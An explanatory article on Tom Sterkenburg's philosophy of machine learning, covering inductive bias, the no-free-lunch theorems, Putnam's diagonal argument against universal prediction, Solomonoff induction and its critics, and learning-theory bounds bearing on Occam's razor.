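# Tom Sterkenburg on inductive bias and the impossibility of a universal learning machine

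## What is inductive bias, and what does Sterkenburg claim about it?

An inductive bias is the set of assumptions that make a learner favour some generalizations of its data over others. A learner needs such assumptions because any finite set of observations fits many patterns, which lead to different predictions about unseen cases. Machine learning researchers treat this as a basic lesson of their field, and philosophers know it as part of the much older problem of induction.

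Tom Sterkenburg's dissertation, *Universal Prediction* (2018), is about whether any method of prediction could perform well in all cases. He wrote it at the University of Groningen and at CWI, the Dutch national research centre for mathematics and computer science. Since 2017 he has worked at the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy, part of LMU Munich, where he now leads "From Bias to Knowledge", a research group supported by the German Research Foundation. In *From Bias to Knowledge*, LMU Munich describes inductive biases as "the assumptions that allow a learning algorithm to learn". Bias in this sense is a requirement for learning rather than a defect.

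### Hume's problem

People expect the patterns they have observed to continue. In 1748 David Hume asked what justifies this expectation. It seems to rest on the principle that nature is uniform, so that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Hume saw two ways to defend this principle. The first is pure reasoning, which fails because a world where the pattern stops tomorrow involves no contradiction. The second is to appeal to experience, since nature has been uniform so far, but inferring from this that it will stay uniform assumes the principle itself.

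In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2021), Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald of CWI, one of his dissertation supervisors, present the argument as a dilemma with these two horns. They add that Hume's point is that we can suppose without contradiction that inductive reasoning will *probably* fail, which is stronger than saying that predictions sometimes fail.

Hume was concerned with human reasoning in general and left it rather vague what "inductive reasoning" consists of. In machine learning, by contrast, a learning algorithm is a fully explicit rule that turns observed data into a prediction or a classifier (a function that assigns a label to every possible case). We can therefore ask in which circumstances the rule succeeds, and sometimes prove the answer.

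### Restriction and preference

In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) use the example of someone choosing mangoes at the Groningen market. The buyer scores each mango on colour, from 0 (dark green) to 1 (dark brown), and on softness, from 0 (rock hard) to 1 (mushy). Each mango is then a point in a square, and a classifier marks the region where good mangoes are predicted to lie. The mangoes the buyer has already eaten are the training data. Infinitely many regions fit the training data but give different predictions for the next mango.

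So the learner needs something besides the data, a bias, to choose among the regions. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the standard definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from consistency with the training examples. According to *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025), Mitchell also proved that a learner without any bias can do no better than memorize.

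In his later textbook, Mitchell distinguishes two forms of inductive bias. With a restriction bias, the learner excludes some hypotheses from the start. The mango buyer, for example, might consider only rules that separate good mangoes from bad ones with a straight line. If the good mangoes are in the middle of the square, neither too green nor too brown and neither too hard nor too soft, no straight line can separate them from the bad ones, however many mangoes the buyer tastes.

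With a preference bias, the learner ranks hypotheses instead of excluding them. The buyer might allow curves of any complexity but accept a more complicated one only if it fits the eaten mangoes well enough to justify the added complexity. Evidence can overcome a preference but not an exclusion. A bad ranking can still lead to a bad choice, because the buyer has to choose today's mango with today's data.

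The two forms often occur together. A Bayesian learner, for example, starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over hypotheses, and updates it as data arrive. The prior imposes a restriction by permanently excluding hypotheses outside its range, and a preference by giving some of the remaining hypotheses more probability than others.

### Three bowls of oatmeal

Sterkenburg and Grünwald use a very small learning problem to show why a bias must have a drawback. Each morning for three days, you get a bowl of oatmeal and guess before eating whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how the earlier bowls turned out. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible histories.

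A prediction rule must give a prediction for every possible record before breakfast. There are seven such records: the empty record on the first day, T or N on the second, and TT, TN, NT or NN on the third. Each allows two possible predictions, so there are 2^7 = 128 rules. Some are sensible and some are perverse, such as the rule that predicts a tasty bowl because the last two were awful.

The simplest rule to check is "always guess tasty", which is wrong once for every N. For comparison, the table also includes a rule that uses the data, "guess tasty on the first day, then guess that each day will be like the day before".

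| History | Error of "always tasty" | Error of "same as yesterday" |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 |
| TTN | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| TNT | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| NTT | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| TNN | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| NTN | 2/3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| NNN | 1 | 1/3 |

"Always tasty" is right every time in one history, has error 1/3 in three, has error 2/3 in another three, and is wrong every time in one. "Same as yesterday" has the same tally, spread over different histories, and so does each of the other 126 rules. This is because any rule makes one guess each morning, and exactly one of the two possible breakfasts makes that guess right. Each sequence of right and wrong guesses, such as right-wrong-right, therefore corresponds to exactly one history. Of the eight possible sequences, one has no errors, three have one error, three have two and one has three.

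If all eight histories are equally probable, every rule has an expected error of 1/2, the same as guessing by coin toss. The computer scientist David Wolpert concluded from results like this that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald dispute that interpretation because it depends on giving every history equal weight.

The table also supports a more modest conclusion, which needs no weights, that one rule can fail on a history that another rule predicts. In the history NTN, "same as yesterday" is wrong on all three days, while a rule that starts with N and then alternates is right on all three. Sterkenburg and Grünwald generalize this to what they call data-only algorithms, whose only input is data. For each such algorithm, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other data-only algorithm does well. This holds in most of the standard settings,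 but they add that it depends on the learning problem and on what counts as doing well, and that one can contrive problems for which it is false.

### Two meanings of "universal"

One might hope that a clever enough method would come out ahead over a period much longer than three days. Sterkenburg's dissertation concerns endless sequences of 0s and 1s, where the predictor gives a probability for the next symbol after seeing all the previous ones. He distinguishes two things a universal predictor might achieve in this setting.

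A universally reliable predictor would, in the long run, predict about as well as someone who knew from the start what mechanism produces the data, whatever that mechanism is. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) limits the mechanisms to computable ones, those whose probabilities a computer program could work out. On the sequence 010101…, the predictor's probability for the correct next symbol must approach 1. If the symbols come from tossing a coin with a 70 per cent chance of heads, its forecast for heads must approach 70 per cent, except on sequences of tosses that together have probability 0.

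A universally optimal predictor does about as well as any rival on every sequence. Sterkenburg measures this by the logarithmic loss, which is −log *p* when the predictor gave probability *p* to the symbol that then appeared. In base 2, a forecast of 1/2 has a loss of 1 and a forecast of 1/8 has a loss of 3. A predictor's total loss is the sum of these losses over the whole sequence. An optimal predictor's total never exceeds a given rival's by more than a constant, which may depend on the rival but not on the sequence or its length.

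Reliability and optimality require different assumptions. Reliability, defined this way, is guaranteed only if the world generates its data computably, and Sterkenburg finds it hard to evaluate whether ours does. Optimality requires no such assumption about the world. On a sequence that no program could generate, a predictor may do terribly and still be optimal, provided that its rivals do about as terribly. The assumption is instead about the rivals, which are limited to the methods that people could actually carry out. Sterkenburg takes these to be the computable ones. He compares the idea to a strategy of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who accepted that nobody can prove induction will succeed and tried to show instead that it succeeds if any method does.

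### Sterkenburg's position

His view comes down to three claims, which rest on different bodies of work.

1. Every data-only procedure has a restrictive bias: it succeeds in some situations and fails in others, including some where a different procedure would have succeeded. Sterkenburg and Grünwald take this from the no-free-lunch theorems, the family of results to which the oatmeal example belongs.
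2. No computable method is universal, whether "universal" means reliable or optimal. The support comes from the dissertation, from *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018) and from *Solomonoff induction*, in which Sterkenburg extends a proof by the philosopher Hilary Putnam to a later proposal by Ray Solomonoff.
3. Some learning algorithms are nevertheless better justified than others, relative to a chosen model class, the set of classifiers or probability distributions from which the algorithm may choose. Here Sterkenburg relies on statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when success on training data carries over to new cases, both in the paper with Grünwald and in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026).

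These claims may be inconsistent. If every procedure has a bias, and Hume was right that no bias has an ultimate justification, then all procedures seem equally unjustified. Sterkenburg's answer to this problem depends on a detail that short summaries of his view tend to omit.

Many standard learning methods take two inputs, the data and a model class that the user picks. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call such methods model-dependent, and write that the generic algorithm "does not itself come with a bias". Their main example is empirical risk minimization, which returns whichever classifier in the class makes the fewest errors on the training data. With the class of straight lines, the mango buyer has a learner biased towards straight boundaries, and choosing quadratic curves instead changes the bias. Without a class, the method has nothing to choose from, so it has no output and no particular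 bias. This account is more precise than the usual summary that every learning algorithm has an inductive bias. Sterkenburg sometimes uses that summary himself, as in *Solomonoff induction*, where he writes that every learning algorithm "must come with restrictive assumptions".

The combination of method and model class does have a bias. Once the user has fixed the class, the combination is a function of the data alone, so the no-free-lunch results apply to it in full. The usual summary can therefore be true of any running learner and still be misleading about the method it uses.

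One of the paper's reviewers objected that even the bare method assumes that the evidence so far is not misleading. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree, and suggest calling this assumption a "meta-bias". They reply that it is already part of the learning problem, which treats old and new cases as independent draws from one fixed source. That seems a fair reply, though it narrows the claim to a generic method having no bias towards particular classifiers. The method still depends on an assumption about how past and future cases are related.

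Not every method divides neatly into two inputs. Nearest-neighbour classification labels a new case by majority vote among the most similar cases in the training data. It needs no model class, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald think it may be better to regard it as data-only. Yet it is universal in the sense that, as Sterkenburg notes, its error approaches the lowest achievable error as the data grow, whatever source the cases come from. This does not conflict with his claim that no computable predictor is universal, because classification theory assumes independent draws from a single source, whereas the sequences in his work on prediction may follow any program. It is also a weak form of universality, because convergence can be arbitrarily slow. For any amount of data, there are sources on which the method still does badly.

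## Can any prediction method be universal?

The natural way to build a universal predictor is to combine all the hypotheses it might ever need. Sterkenburg starts from this idea because it almost works. There are infinitely many computable hypotheses about a sequence of 0s and 1s, but each corresponds to a program, and a program is a finite text, so they fit into a numbered list P1, P2, P3 and so on. Each hypothesis gives a probability to every finite sequence. Now give each hypothesis a positive weight, with weights that add up to no more than 1. The mixture's probability for a sequence x is

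M(x) = w1·P1(x) + w2·P2(x) + w3·P3(x) + …

and its forecast that the next symbol will be 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x with a 1 added at the end.

A mixture of two hypotheses shows how this method learns. Suppose "the symbols come from a fair coin" has weight 1023/1024 and "every symbol is 1" has weight 1/1024. The first forecast gives 1 a probability barely above 1/2. Each 1 that appears halves the weight of the coin hypothesis relative to the other. After ten 1s the two weights are about equal and the probability of another 1 is about 3/4, and after twenty it is above 99.9 per cent.

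Starting out undecided adds only a limited amount of loss. M(x) is a sum of non-negative terms, so it is at least as large as any single term wi·Pi(x). Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of Pi by at most −log wi. For a weight of 1/1024, this limit is 10 bits on every sequence, however long. In the example, someone certain of 1s from the start would have zero loss on an endless run of 1s, while the mixture's total loss would rise towards 10 bits without reaching it.

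The mixture is also reliable. Any event with positive probability under one of the hypotheses has positive probability under the mixture. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 then implies that if Pi generates the data, the mixture's forecasts approach those of Pi with probability 1. A mixture of all computable hypotheses is therefore universally reliable, and universally optimal as long as its rivals are computable. But the mixture is not computable, so nobody could carry out this method.

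### Putnam's diagonal argument

No cleverer construction can remove this flaw. Hilary Putnam proved this in 1963, in a criticism of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who was looking for a logical rule for how strongly evidence supports a prediction. Putnam required such a rule to be computable and to eventually pick up every computable pattern, and he showed that no rule can meet both requirements.

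For any computable predictor, we can construct a computable sequence that it predicts badly. We choose a first symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. Such a symbol always exists, because the two probabilities add up to 1. We then choose each later symbol the same way, using the predictor's forecast given the symbols so far. Since the predictor is computable, so is the sequence. The predictor never gives the correct next symbol a probability above 1/2, so it loses at least one bit per symbol, while a program that follows the same procedure would predict the sequence perfectly.

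Laplace's rule, a classic formula for estimating a probability from past cases, is a good example of a prediction method that can be made to fail. It forecasts a 1 with probability (ones + 1)/(trials + 2). If the forecast is exactly 1/2, we set the next symbol to 1.

| Symbols so far | Forecast for 1 | Next symbol | Probability the rule gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
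| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10101 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 |

The result is 101010…, an obvious alternating pattern. Laplace's rule never captures it, because the rule uses only the counts of 0s and 1s so far. After ten symbols its total loss is about 11.4 bits, which is worse than the 10 bits lost by predicting 1/2 every time.

One could patch the rule by mixing it half and half with the hypothesis "101010…". The patched predictor then loses at most 1 bit on the alternating pattern, but applying the same recipe to it gives a new sequence, 01101010…, on which it fails. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), who defend universal prediction, accept in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that every computable predictor can do infinitely worse than a rival that needs about the same computing time. Adding such rivals to the mixture makes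 it much slower, and another rival can still beat it.

Putnam thought that scientists escape his proof by keeping a queue of proposed hypotheses and predicting with the earliest one that fits the data so far. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, the scientists' predictions will eventually be right and stay right. Sterkenburg, following earlier work by Kevin Kelly and colleagues, replies that the queue faces the same problem. No program can produce a queue of exactly the computable hypotheses, so a computable queue leaves some pattern out. And if scientists may take their queue from outside the method, then a Bayesian may take a list of hypotheses from outside too, with the same guarantee of learning any hypothesis on the list. The proof thus applies to every complete procedure from data to predictions, Bayesian or not. The general Bayesian method and Putnam's escape it only because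 they are incomplete until someone supplies the hypotheses, much like the model-dependent algorithms that Sterkenburg and Grünwald later described.

### Solomonoff and Levin's way round

Ray Solomonoff's 1964 proposal, which Leonid Levin made mathematically precise around 1970, appears to make universal prediction possible. It relies on a technique from the theory of computation, which is to include programs that sometimes run forever without giving an answer. No program can list all the computable functions that return a number for every input. If one could, we could define a new function whose value at n is one more than the value of the nth function at n. The new function would be computable and return a number for every input, yet differ from every function on the list. This contradiction disappears when the list may include programs that sometimes give no answer, because the new function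 then has no value wherever the nth program gives no answer for n, and so need not differ from that program. A program can list this wider class, and the class contains a universal member that can imitate all the others.

Solomonoff and Levin do the same with probabilities. They feed coin tosses to a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. The probability that its output begins with x is the sum of 2^(−length) over all the inputs that make it print x, counting each only up to the point where x appears. Some inputs make the machine stop printing, so the probabilities of a string's continuations can add up to less than the probability of the string itself. For example, the output might begin with 10 with probability 0.20, with 100 with probability 0.08, and with 101 with probability 0.07. In the remaining 0.05, the machine prints nothing after 10. Mathematicians call an assignment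 that allows this shortfall a semi-measure.

These values are also only semi-computable. We can keep running more inputs for longer, and raise the estimate for x each time we find another input that produces it. The estimate never falls and it approaches the true value, but we never know how far off it is.

The class of all semi-computable semi-measures, unlike the class of computable hypotheses, has a member that dominates every other member. One semi-measure dominates another if its probability for every sequence is at least some fixed fraction of the other's. The regret bound relies on this property. The semi-measure of a universal machine dominates the whole class and equals a weighted mixture of its members. The Solomonoff-Levin predictor uses this semi-measure to make its forecasts, and it has infinitely many versions, one for each universal machine.

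### Why the escape fails

Sterkenburg found a gap in the argument that, if we count everything in the wider class as a possible prediction method, this predictor is both universal and a possible method. A prediction is a ratio of two sequence probabilities, M(x1)/M(x). More computing can only raise the estimates of these probabilities, but their ratio can rise or fall. If the estimates are 0.10 for x1 and 0.20 for x, the prediction is 0.5. If more computing raises only the second, to 0.25, the prediction drops to 0.4. So approximating the underlying semi-measure from below does not give us a way to approximate the predictions from below.

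A second diagonal argument shows that no other way exists either. Suppose we could approximate the forecasts from below. Then we would eventually find out whenever a forecast was above 1/2. We could search for a run of 1s after which the forecast for another 1 is above 1/2, and put a 0 after that run. We could then search for a further run of 1s that brings the forecast above 1/2 again, add another 0, and so on forever. Each search must succeed, because a sequence that continues with 1s forever is computable and the predictor is reliable on computable sequences. The whole sequence is therefore computable, but the predictor gives each of these infinitely many 0s a probability below 1/2, which contradicts its reliability. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter first proved in 2015, with a different argument, that the predictions are not semi-computable.

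The predictions are still computable in a weaker sense, because a program can produce a series of estimates that eventually settles on the right value, though it may swing up and down on the way. If we accepted this as good enough for a prediction method, all predictors of this kind would count as rivals, and Putnam's original argument would apply again. For each of them there is a sequence, computable in the same weak sense, that it never learns. Sterkenburg shows that the same problem arises however far one relaxes the standard of computability.

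In practice, a forecaster also has to announce a number before the next symbol arrives, so the computation has to stop at some point. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the forecaster is using a computable predictor, which cannot be universal. Without such a rule, the forecaster has no way to compute the forecasts.

Even if one gives up the claim that the Solomonoff-Levin predictor is optimal, it is still universally reliable. But so is the plain mixture of computable hypotheses, which is also incomputable and has ordinary probabilities. The missing probability in a semi-measure is hard to interpret. One common reading treats it as the chance that the sequence ends, which for an artificial agent would mean death. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) propose to read it as ignorance instead, so that a semi-measure represents a set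 of probability distributions. They call their analysis exploratory. Their reading may give the missing probability a better meaning, but Putnam's proof applies to any computable predictor, however its numbers are interpreted.

### Does the theory justify Occam's razor?

Solomonoff's formula gives more probability to sequences with short descriptions. Many writers therefore take it as a proof of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. Their argument, as Sterkenburg (2016) reconstructs it in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, is that predictors based on this formula favour simplicity and are reliable in essentially every case, so favouring simplicity leads to the truth.

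Sterkenburg answers by writing the same predictors in another form. Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Hutter proved that they are exactly the mixtures of all semi-computable hypotheses with semi-computable weights. In this form, a preference for simplicity becomes the assumption that the data come from some semi-computable source. "Essentially every case" then means every case in which that assumption is true. "We got out what we put in, after all," he writes. Any mixture is reliable if one of its hypotheses is true, whether or not those hypotheses are simple.

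In his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg adds that dominance makes these predictors reliable, and that dominance does not depend on how we write them down. If we fed the machine tosses of a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, inputs of the same length would no longer all have the same probability. The link between short descriptions and high probability would be lost, but we could still build the same class of predictors. This removes one argument for Occam's razor but leaves open whether simplicity helps for some other reason.

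### The gold standard

Most defenders of Solomonoff induction know that nobody can run it. Solomonoff himself wrote in 1997 that it could still serve as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". On this view, real systems approximate the ideal more closely as computing power grows. For example, one can limit how long each program may run and then raise the limit. In 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues, including Hutter, trained a neural network on the output of random programs with a time limit, to teach it to predict roughly as Solomonoff induction does.

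Sterkenburg first asks whether "approximating the ideal" describes anything in particular. For any computable method, such as Laplace's rule, one can design a universal machine that runs only that method within the chosen limits. The method then counts as an approximation of that machine's Solomonoff-Levin predictor. So the claim that machine learning is moving towards the ideal would be true whatever methods researchers had invented.

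The gold standard has a different weakness as advice. Universal reliability distinguishes the ideal, but by Putnam's proof no computable approximation has it, however high the time limit. The theory also gives no guidance on which approximations are better in the short run. Sterkenburg thinks the only advice left is to include as many hypotheses as possible, and asks, "did we need all this math for that?"

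The predictions also depend on the choice of universal machine. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, illustrates this with two short Python programs. One prints 0s for ever, and a slightly longer one prints ten 0s and then 1s for ever. After ten 0s, a predictor based on Python would favour another 0. But in a language with different basic operations, the second program could be shorter, and a predictor based on that language would favour a 1.

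The usual defence is that the choice of universal machine matters little. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the field's custom of proving only theorems that hold for every universal machine. This works because any universal machine can imitate any other using a translator. If the translator is 1,000 bits long, using the other machine adds at most about 1,000 bits to the total loss. That is negligible over a billion symbols, but over the first thousand it is as much as a coin-tosser would lose, so the guarantee is empty there. Translators can also be any length. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) regards Solomonoff induction as the ideal for a predictor with unlimited computing, but grants that a poor choice of machine can make the error bounds arbitrarily large.

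Averaging over all the machines does not avoid the need to choose one. Young proves that a weighted mixture of all Solomonoff predictors is itself a Solomonoff predictor. He wants to model learning from a whole dataset, where the data shift the weights from one machine to another. But someone has to set the initial weights, and by his theorem that amounts to choosing a machine. Sterkenburg thinks that an argument for one machine over the others is an argument for a particular inductive bias, and that it would be more useful to make that argument openly.

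### Neth's dilemma

Neth argues that defenders of Solomonoff prediction cannot give both of their standard replies to critics, because approximations to Solomonoff predictors need not converge. Defenders answer the complaint that the choice of machine is arbitrary by saying that all Solomonoff predictors converge as data accumulate, and the complaint that the predictor is incomputable by saying that we can approximate it.

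Two Solomonoff predictors converge because each dominates the other, so they agree on which events have probability zero. Computable approximations can disagree about this, because by Putnam's argument each gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and that sequence can differ between approximations. Neth's simplest illustration uses a predictor that always gives each next symbol probability 1/2. If ties go to 0, its diagonal sequence is an endless run of 0s, to which it gives probability zero. Another computable predictor can give that sequence probability one. If the data are all 0s, the two will disagree about the next symbol forever. Neth also cites Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart's theorem that if one prior gives positive probability to something another rules out, then the first prior also gives positive probability to shared evidence driving the two towards maximal disagreement.

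If acceptable approximations had to assign probability zero to the same events, they would converge, but they would all exclude some of the same computable sequences from the start. Excluding them is a substantive assumption about the world, the kind Solomonoff's theory was supposed to avoid.

A referee suggested to Neth that the approximations are only calculating tools, and that an agent's real probabilities could still be Solomonoff's. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have incomputable probabilities, since it seems able to represent and act on only computable ones. He does not settle what it takes to have a prior, so this part of his argument is less secure than the mathematics. The mathematics shows only that convergence is not guaranteed, and two sensible approximations may well agree on most of the data they are given. Defenders who rely on this agreement would need to say what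 makes an approximation sensible.

### Accessibility instead of simplicity

Ebtekar and colleagues give the fullest recent defence. They start from what they call an information vantage point, which is everything the learner or its builder can already access. They neither look for the most natural machine nor rely on convergence. An example would be a computer on which short commands can fetch any file, software library or web page that exists today. *Hamlet* is a long text, but it has a short description on this computer because a short command downloads it. Next year's sports results have no such description, since no short command can fetch them.

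Their main theorem is about Solomonoff induction run from such a vantage point. On any data, the ideal predictor's extra loss compared with a rival is at most the information that the rival's program contains about the data beyond what the available information provides, plus a constant. A rival with 500 bits of next year's results written into it could win by about 500 bits. They also prove that a short program cannot be expected to create such information, even by using random numbers. As in Reichenbach's strategy, they conclude that "no realistic alternative is substantially better" without promising that the ideal will predict accurately.

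Accessibility is a better answer to the choice of machine than long-run convergence, because it ties the choice to facts about the learner's situation. Ebtekar and colleagues agree with Sterkenburg that every learner needs a bias, and they propose accessibility as the right one. But something still has to determine which of the available items have short addresses. They come close to this point when they discuss Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every possible book. Directions to a particular book there are as long as the book, unless someone has put it in a special place. The constant in the theorem also depends on the reference machine, although they note that one can choose a machine that keeps the constant small.

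The problem of computability remains, because nobody can run the predictor in the theorem. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that real systems could aim for its bound when they have much more computing power than their rivals, but they leave the trade-off between computing time and data to others. Their suggestion partly answers Sterkenburg's complaint that approximations lose what was good about the ideal. The regret bound holds for any list of hypotheses, including a finite list of predictors that all run within a time limit. A mixture of these is computable, and its extra loss relative to each of them is bounded on every sequence. The mixture has a diagonal sequence, as every computable predictor must, but no predictor on the list can predict that sequence well, because otherwise the mixture would have learned to.

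So an approximation can keep a guarantee relative to predictors of limited size and speed. The advice is still to include many hypotheses, but it now comes with a bound. The bound's usefulness depends on the weights. If the best predictor on the list has a weight of 2^(−1000), the mixture may lose up to 1,000 bits more than that predictor, and on a sequence of a thousand symbols this guarantees nothing better than tossing a coin. The choice of weights therefore determines which patterns the mixture can learn from a realistic amount of data.

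## If every learner is biased, can any learner be justified?

A learner's model class or weights determine what it can learn from a realistic amount of data, and no choice of these suits every situation. David Wolpert drew a much stronger conclusion, that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. This would mean that mathematics gives no reason to prefer any of them. One of his examples was cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between algorithms. In its simplest form, one trains each candidate on half of the data, counts its errors on the other half and keeps the candidate with the fewest. According to Wolpert, this method is as well founded as anti-cross-validation, which keeps the candidate with the most errors.

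His theorem applies the reasoning of the oatmeal example to cases outside the training data. If the training data contain six of eight possible cases, there are four ways to label the other two. Any classifier gets both right under one labelling, only one right under two of the labellings, and neither right under the fourth. If all four labellings are equally probable, the expected error on these two cases is 1/2, whatever the six known labels are.

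### What the uniform average assumes

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to treating all labellings as equally probable. Each unseen label would then be a coin toss, however many examples the learner had already seen. They quote a 1995 paper by Rao and colleagues, which describes this as a universe "in which learning is impossible". All algorithms do equally well in such a universe, but this is no reason to think them equally good in ours.

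Wolpert replied that nobody can rule out such a universe in advance, so people who think the real distribution favours their algorithm have to show that it does. Several critics accepted this burden and answered that our world is clearly regular, the kind of claim Hume found so hard to justify. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the critics should have asked Wolpert to justify his own distribution. Its probabilities could be degrees of belief, but philosophers and statisticians have long abandoned the idea that ignorance requires these to be uniform. If they are physical chances, Wolpert needs to explain what it means for learning situations to arise by chance, and why the chances would be equal.

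In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, Wolpert (2021) denies making any such assumption. He calls the theorems a mathematical tool for comparing algorithms, and points out that a similar result holds if we allow any distribution over situations and then average uniformly over the distributions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald had replied to an earlier version of this argument that the same question comes up one level higher, because someone has to explain why all the distributions should count equally. Without an explanation, the theorem is only a count of situations, which is not a reason to use one algorithm rather than another.

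Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep the weaker claim that no data-only algorithm is universal, which can be proved without averaging over possible situations. Putnam proved one instance of it. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David give another in a standard textbook. They show that for any algorithm trained on at most half of the possible cases, there is a situation where its expected error is at least 1/4 while some other algorithm makes no errors.

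The claim that no learning algorithm is universal depends on the learning problem and the standard of success, so it can fail. For instance, if we make Wolpert's uniform distribution part of the problem, there is only one possible situation. All algorithms do equally well in it, so each trivially counts as universal. Even where the claim is true, some algorithms can be clearly better than others. Gordon Belot has studied prediction problems in which no algorithm is best, because for every algorithm, another succeeds in all the same situations and in some others.

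### A guarantee relative to a model class

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that what we can reasonably ask of a model-dependent method, such as empirical risk minimization, is that it does as well as possible with whatever class it is given. For a finite class F and n training examples, they prove that

expected true risk of the chosen classifier ≤ lowest true risk in F + √(ln|F| / (2n))

With a million classifiers and 10,000 examples, the last term is about 0.026. If the best classifier in the class errs on 10 per cent of new cases, the chosen one will err on at most about 12.6 per cent in expectation. A thousand times as many classifiers would raise the term only to 0.032, because it depends on the logarithm of their number.

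A classifier with few training errors may just happen to suit the examples that turned up, so the proof requires a limit on the effect of luck. For a single classifier picked in advance, the training error equals the true risk on average, and the probability of a large deviation falls exponentially as the number of examples grows. A bigger class has more chances of containing a lucky classifier, but these probabilities are so small that it takes a huge number of classifiers to make a large deviation likely. On average, luck can contribute at most the square-root term. The chosen classifier makes no more training errors than the best one, whose training error equals its true risk on average. Together these facts give the bound, which holds for every source of data, as long as old and new cases are independent draws from that source.

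The same proof works in reverse for a method that picks the classifier with the most training errors. In the example, its expected true risk is within 0.026 of the highest in the class. If the worst classifier errs on 90 per cent of new cases, this method will on average err on at least 87.4 per cent. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call it "an aberration" to claim that the two methods are equally justified.

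Cross-validation has a similar guarantee, because the candidates produce a finite class of classifiers. With a thousand candidates and 10,000 examples, cross-validation that trains on half the data and validates on the other half has an expected error at most 0.026 higher than that of the best candidate trained on half the data. Anti-cross-validation comes within the same margin of the worst candidate.

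### How the theorem and the guarantee can both be true

These guarantees seem to contradict Wolpert's theorem, in which all algorithms have the same average error. Wolpert measures error only on cases outside the training data, while the bound counts all cases, but this rarely makes much difference. If each case has 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations are equally likely, and there are fewer than a million training examples, the two measures differ by less than about one in a million in expectation.

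Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain the apparent conflict by pointing out that, under the uniform average, even the best classifier in the class is hardly better than guessing, so a good method can gain almost nothing by finding it. Empirical risk minimization has an expected error of 1/2 under this average. In the example, the bound puts that error at most 0.026 above the best classifier's, so the best classifier must have an average error of at least about 0.474. By the same reasoning, the worst has an average error of at most about 0.526.

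Wolpert gives an example in which anti-cross-validation does better than cross-validation. One candidate predicts that every new case will have the label that was more common in the training data, and the other predicts the less common label. The two always disagree, so their error rates add up to 1. Cross-validation picks one of them and anti-cross-validation picks the other. If all cases have the same label, anti-cross-validation is always wrong. By the no-free-lunch theorem, it must therefore beat a coin toss in other situations where cross-validation does not.

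Wolpert is right about this, but the bound limits how much such situations matter. Because the candidates' errors add up to 1, the better candidate's expected error is never above 1/2. With 10,000 examples and few repeated cases, the half-and-half version of cross-validation then has an expected error of at most about 0.51. So anti-cross-validation can win only narrowly but can lose completely. Its many narrow wins can balance its few heavy losses in a uniform average, but that is a poor reason to use it.

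### Capacity and Occam's razor

The bound above is useless for the class of straight lines, because there are infinitely many of them. Learning theory replaces the number of classifiers with capacity, which measures how flexibly a class can fit arbitrary labels. The usual measure for two labels is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines can label the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but there is no set of four points that they can label in every way. For example, no line separates one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other pair. The class of straight lines therefore has dimension 3.

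If a class can fit any labels, a low training error is no evidence that a classifier will do well on new data, because the class would have fitted random labels just as well. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that a class has a guarantee on the generalization gap if and only if its dimension is finite. With enough examples, the training error is then probably close to the true risk for all classifiers in the class at once, whatever the source of the data. The lower the dimension, the smaller the gap for a given number of examples.

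Sterkenburg's 2025 paper builds what he calls the core argument for Occam's razor on this theorem. The guarantee requires a simple model class, meaning one with low capacity. The argument does not assume that the world is simple. If good mangoes lie in the middle of the buyer's square, straight lines will predict badly, but their training error will probably be high too, so the buyer can discover the problem and try another class. However, the guarantee applies before the data are drawn, and Sterkenburg notes that concluding that a particular classifier with a low training error is probably good takes a further step of reasoning.

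Capacity is a property of classes, not of individual classifiers. A class of ten very wiggly curves has low capacity, while the class of sine curves has infinite capacity even though its members differ only in frequency. Sterkenburg's argument therefore avoids a dispute about individual hypotheses. Daniel Herrmann argued that learning theory gives no reason to prefer simple hypotheses, because equally efficient "anti-Occam" algorithms favour the most complex ones. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that he omitted conditions that rule out these algorithms, though they defend Occam algorithms only as a practical tool.

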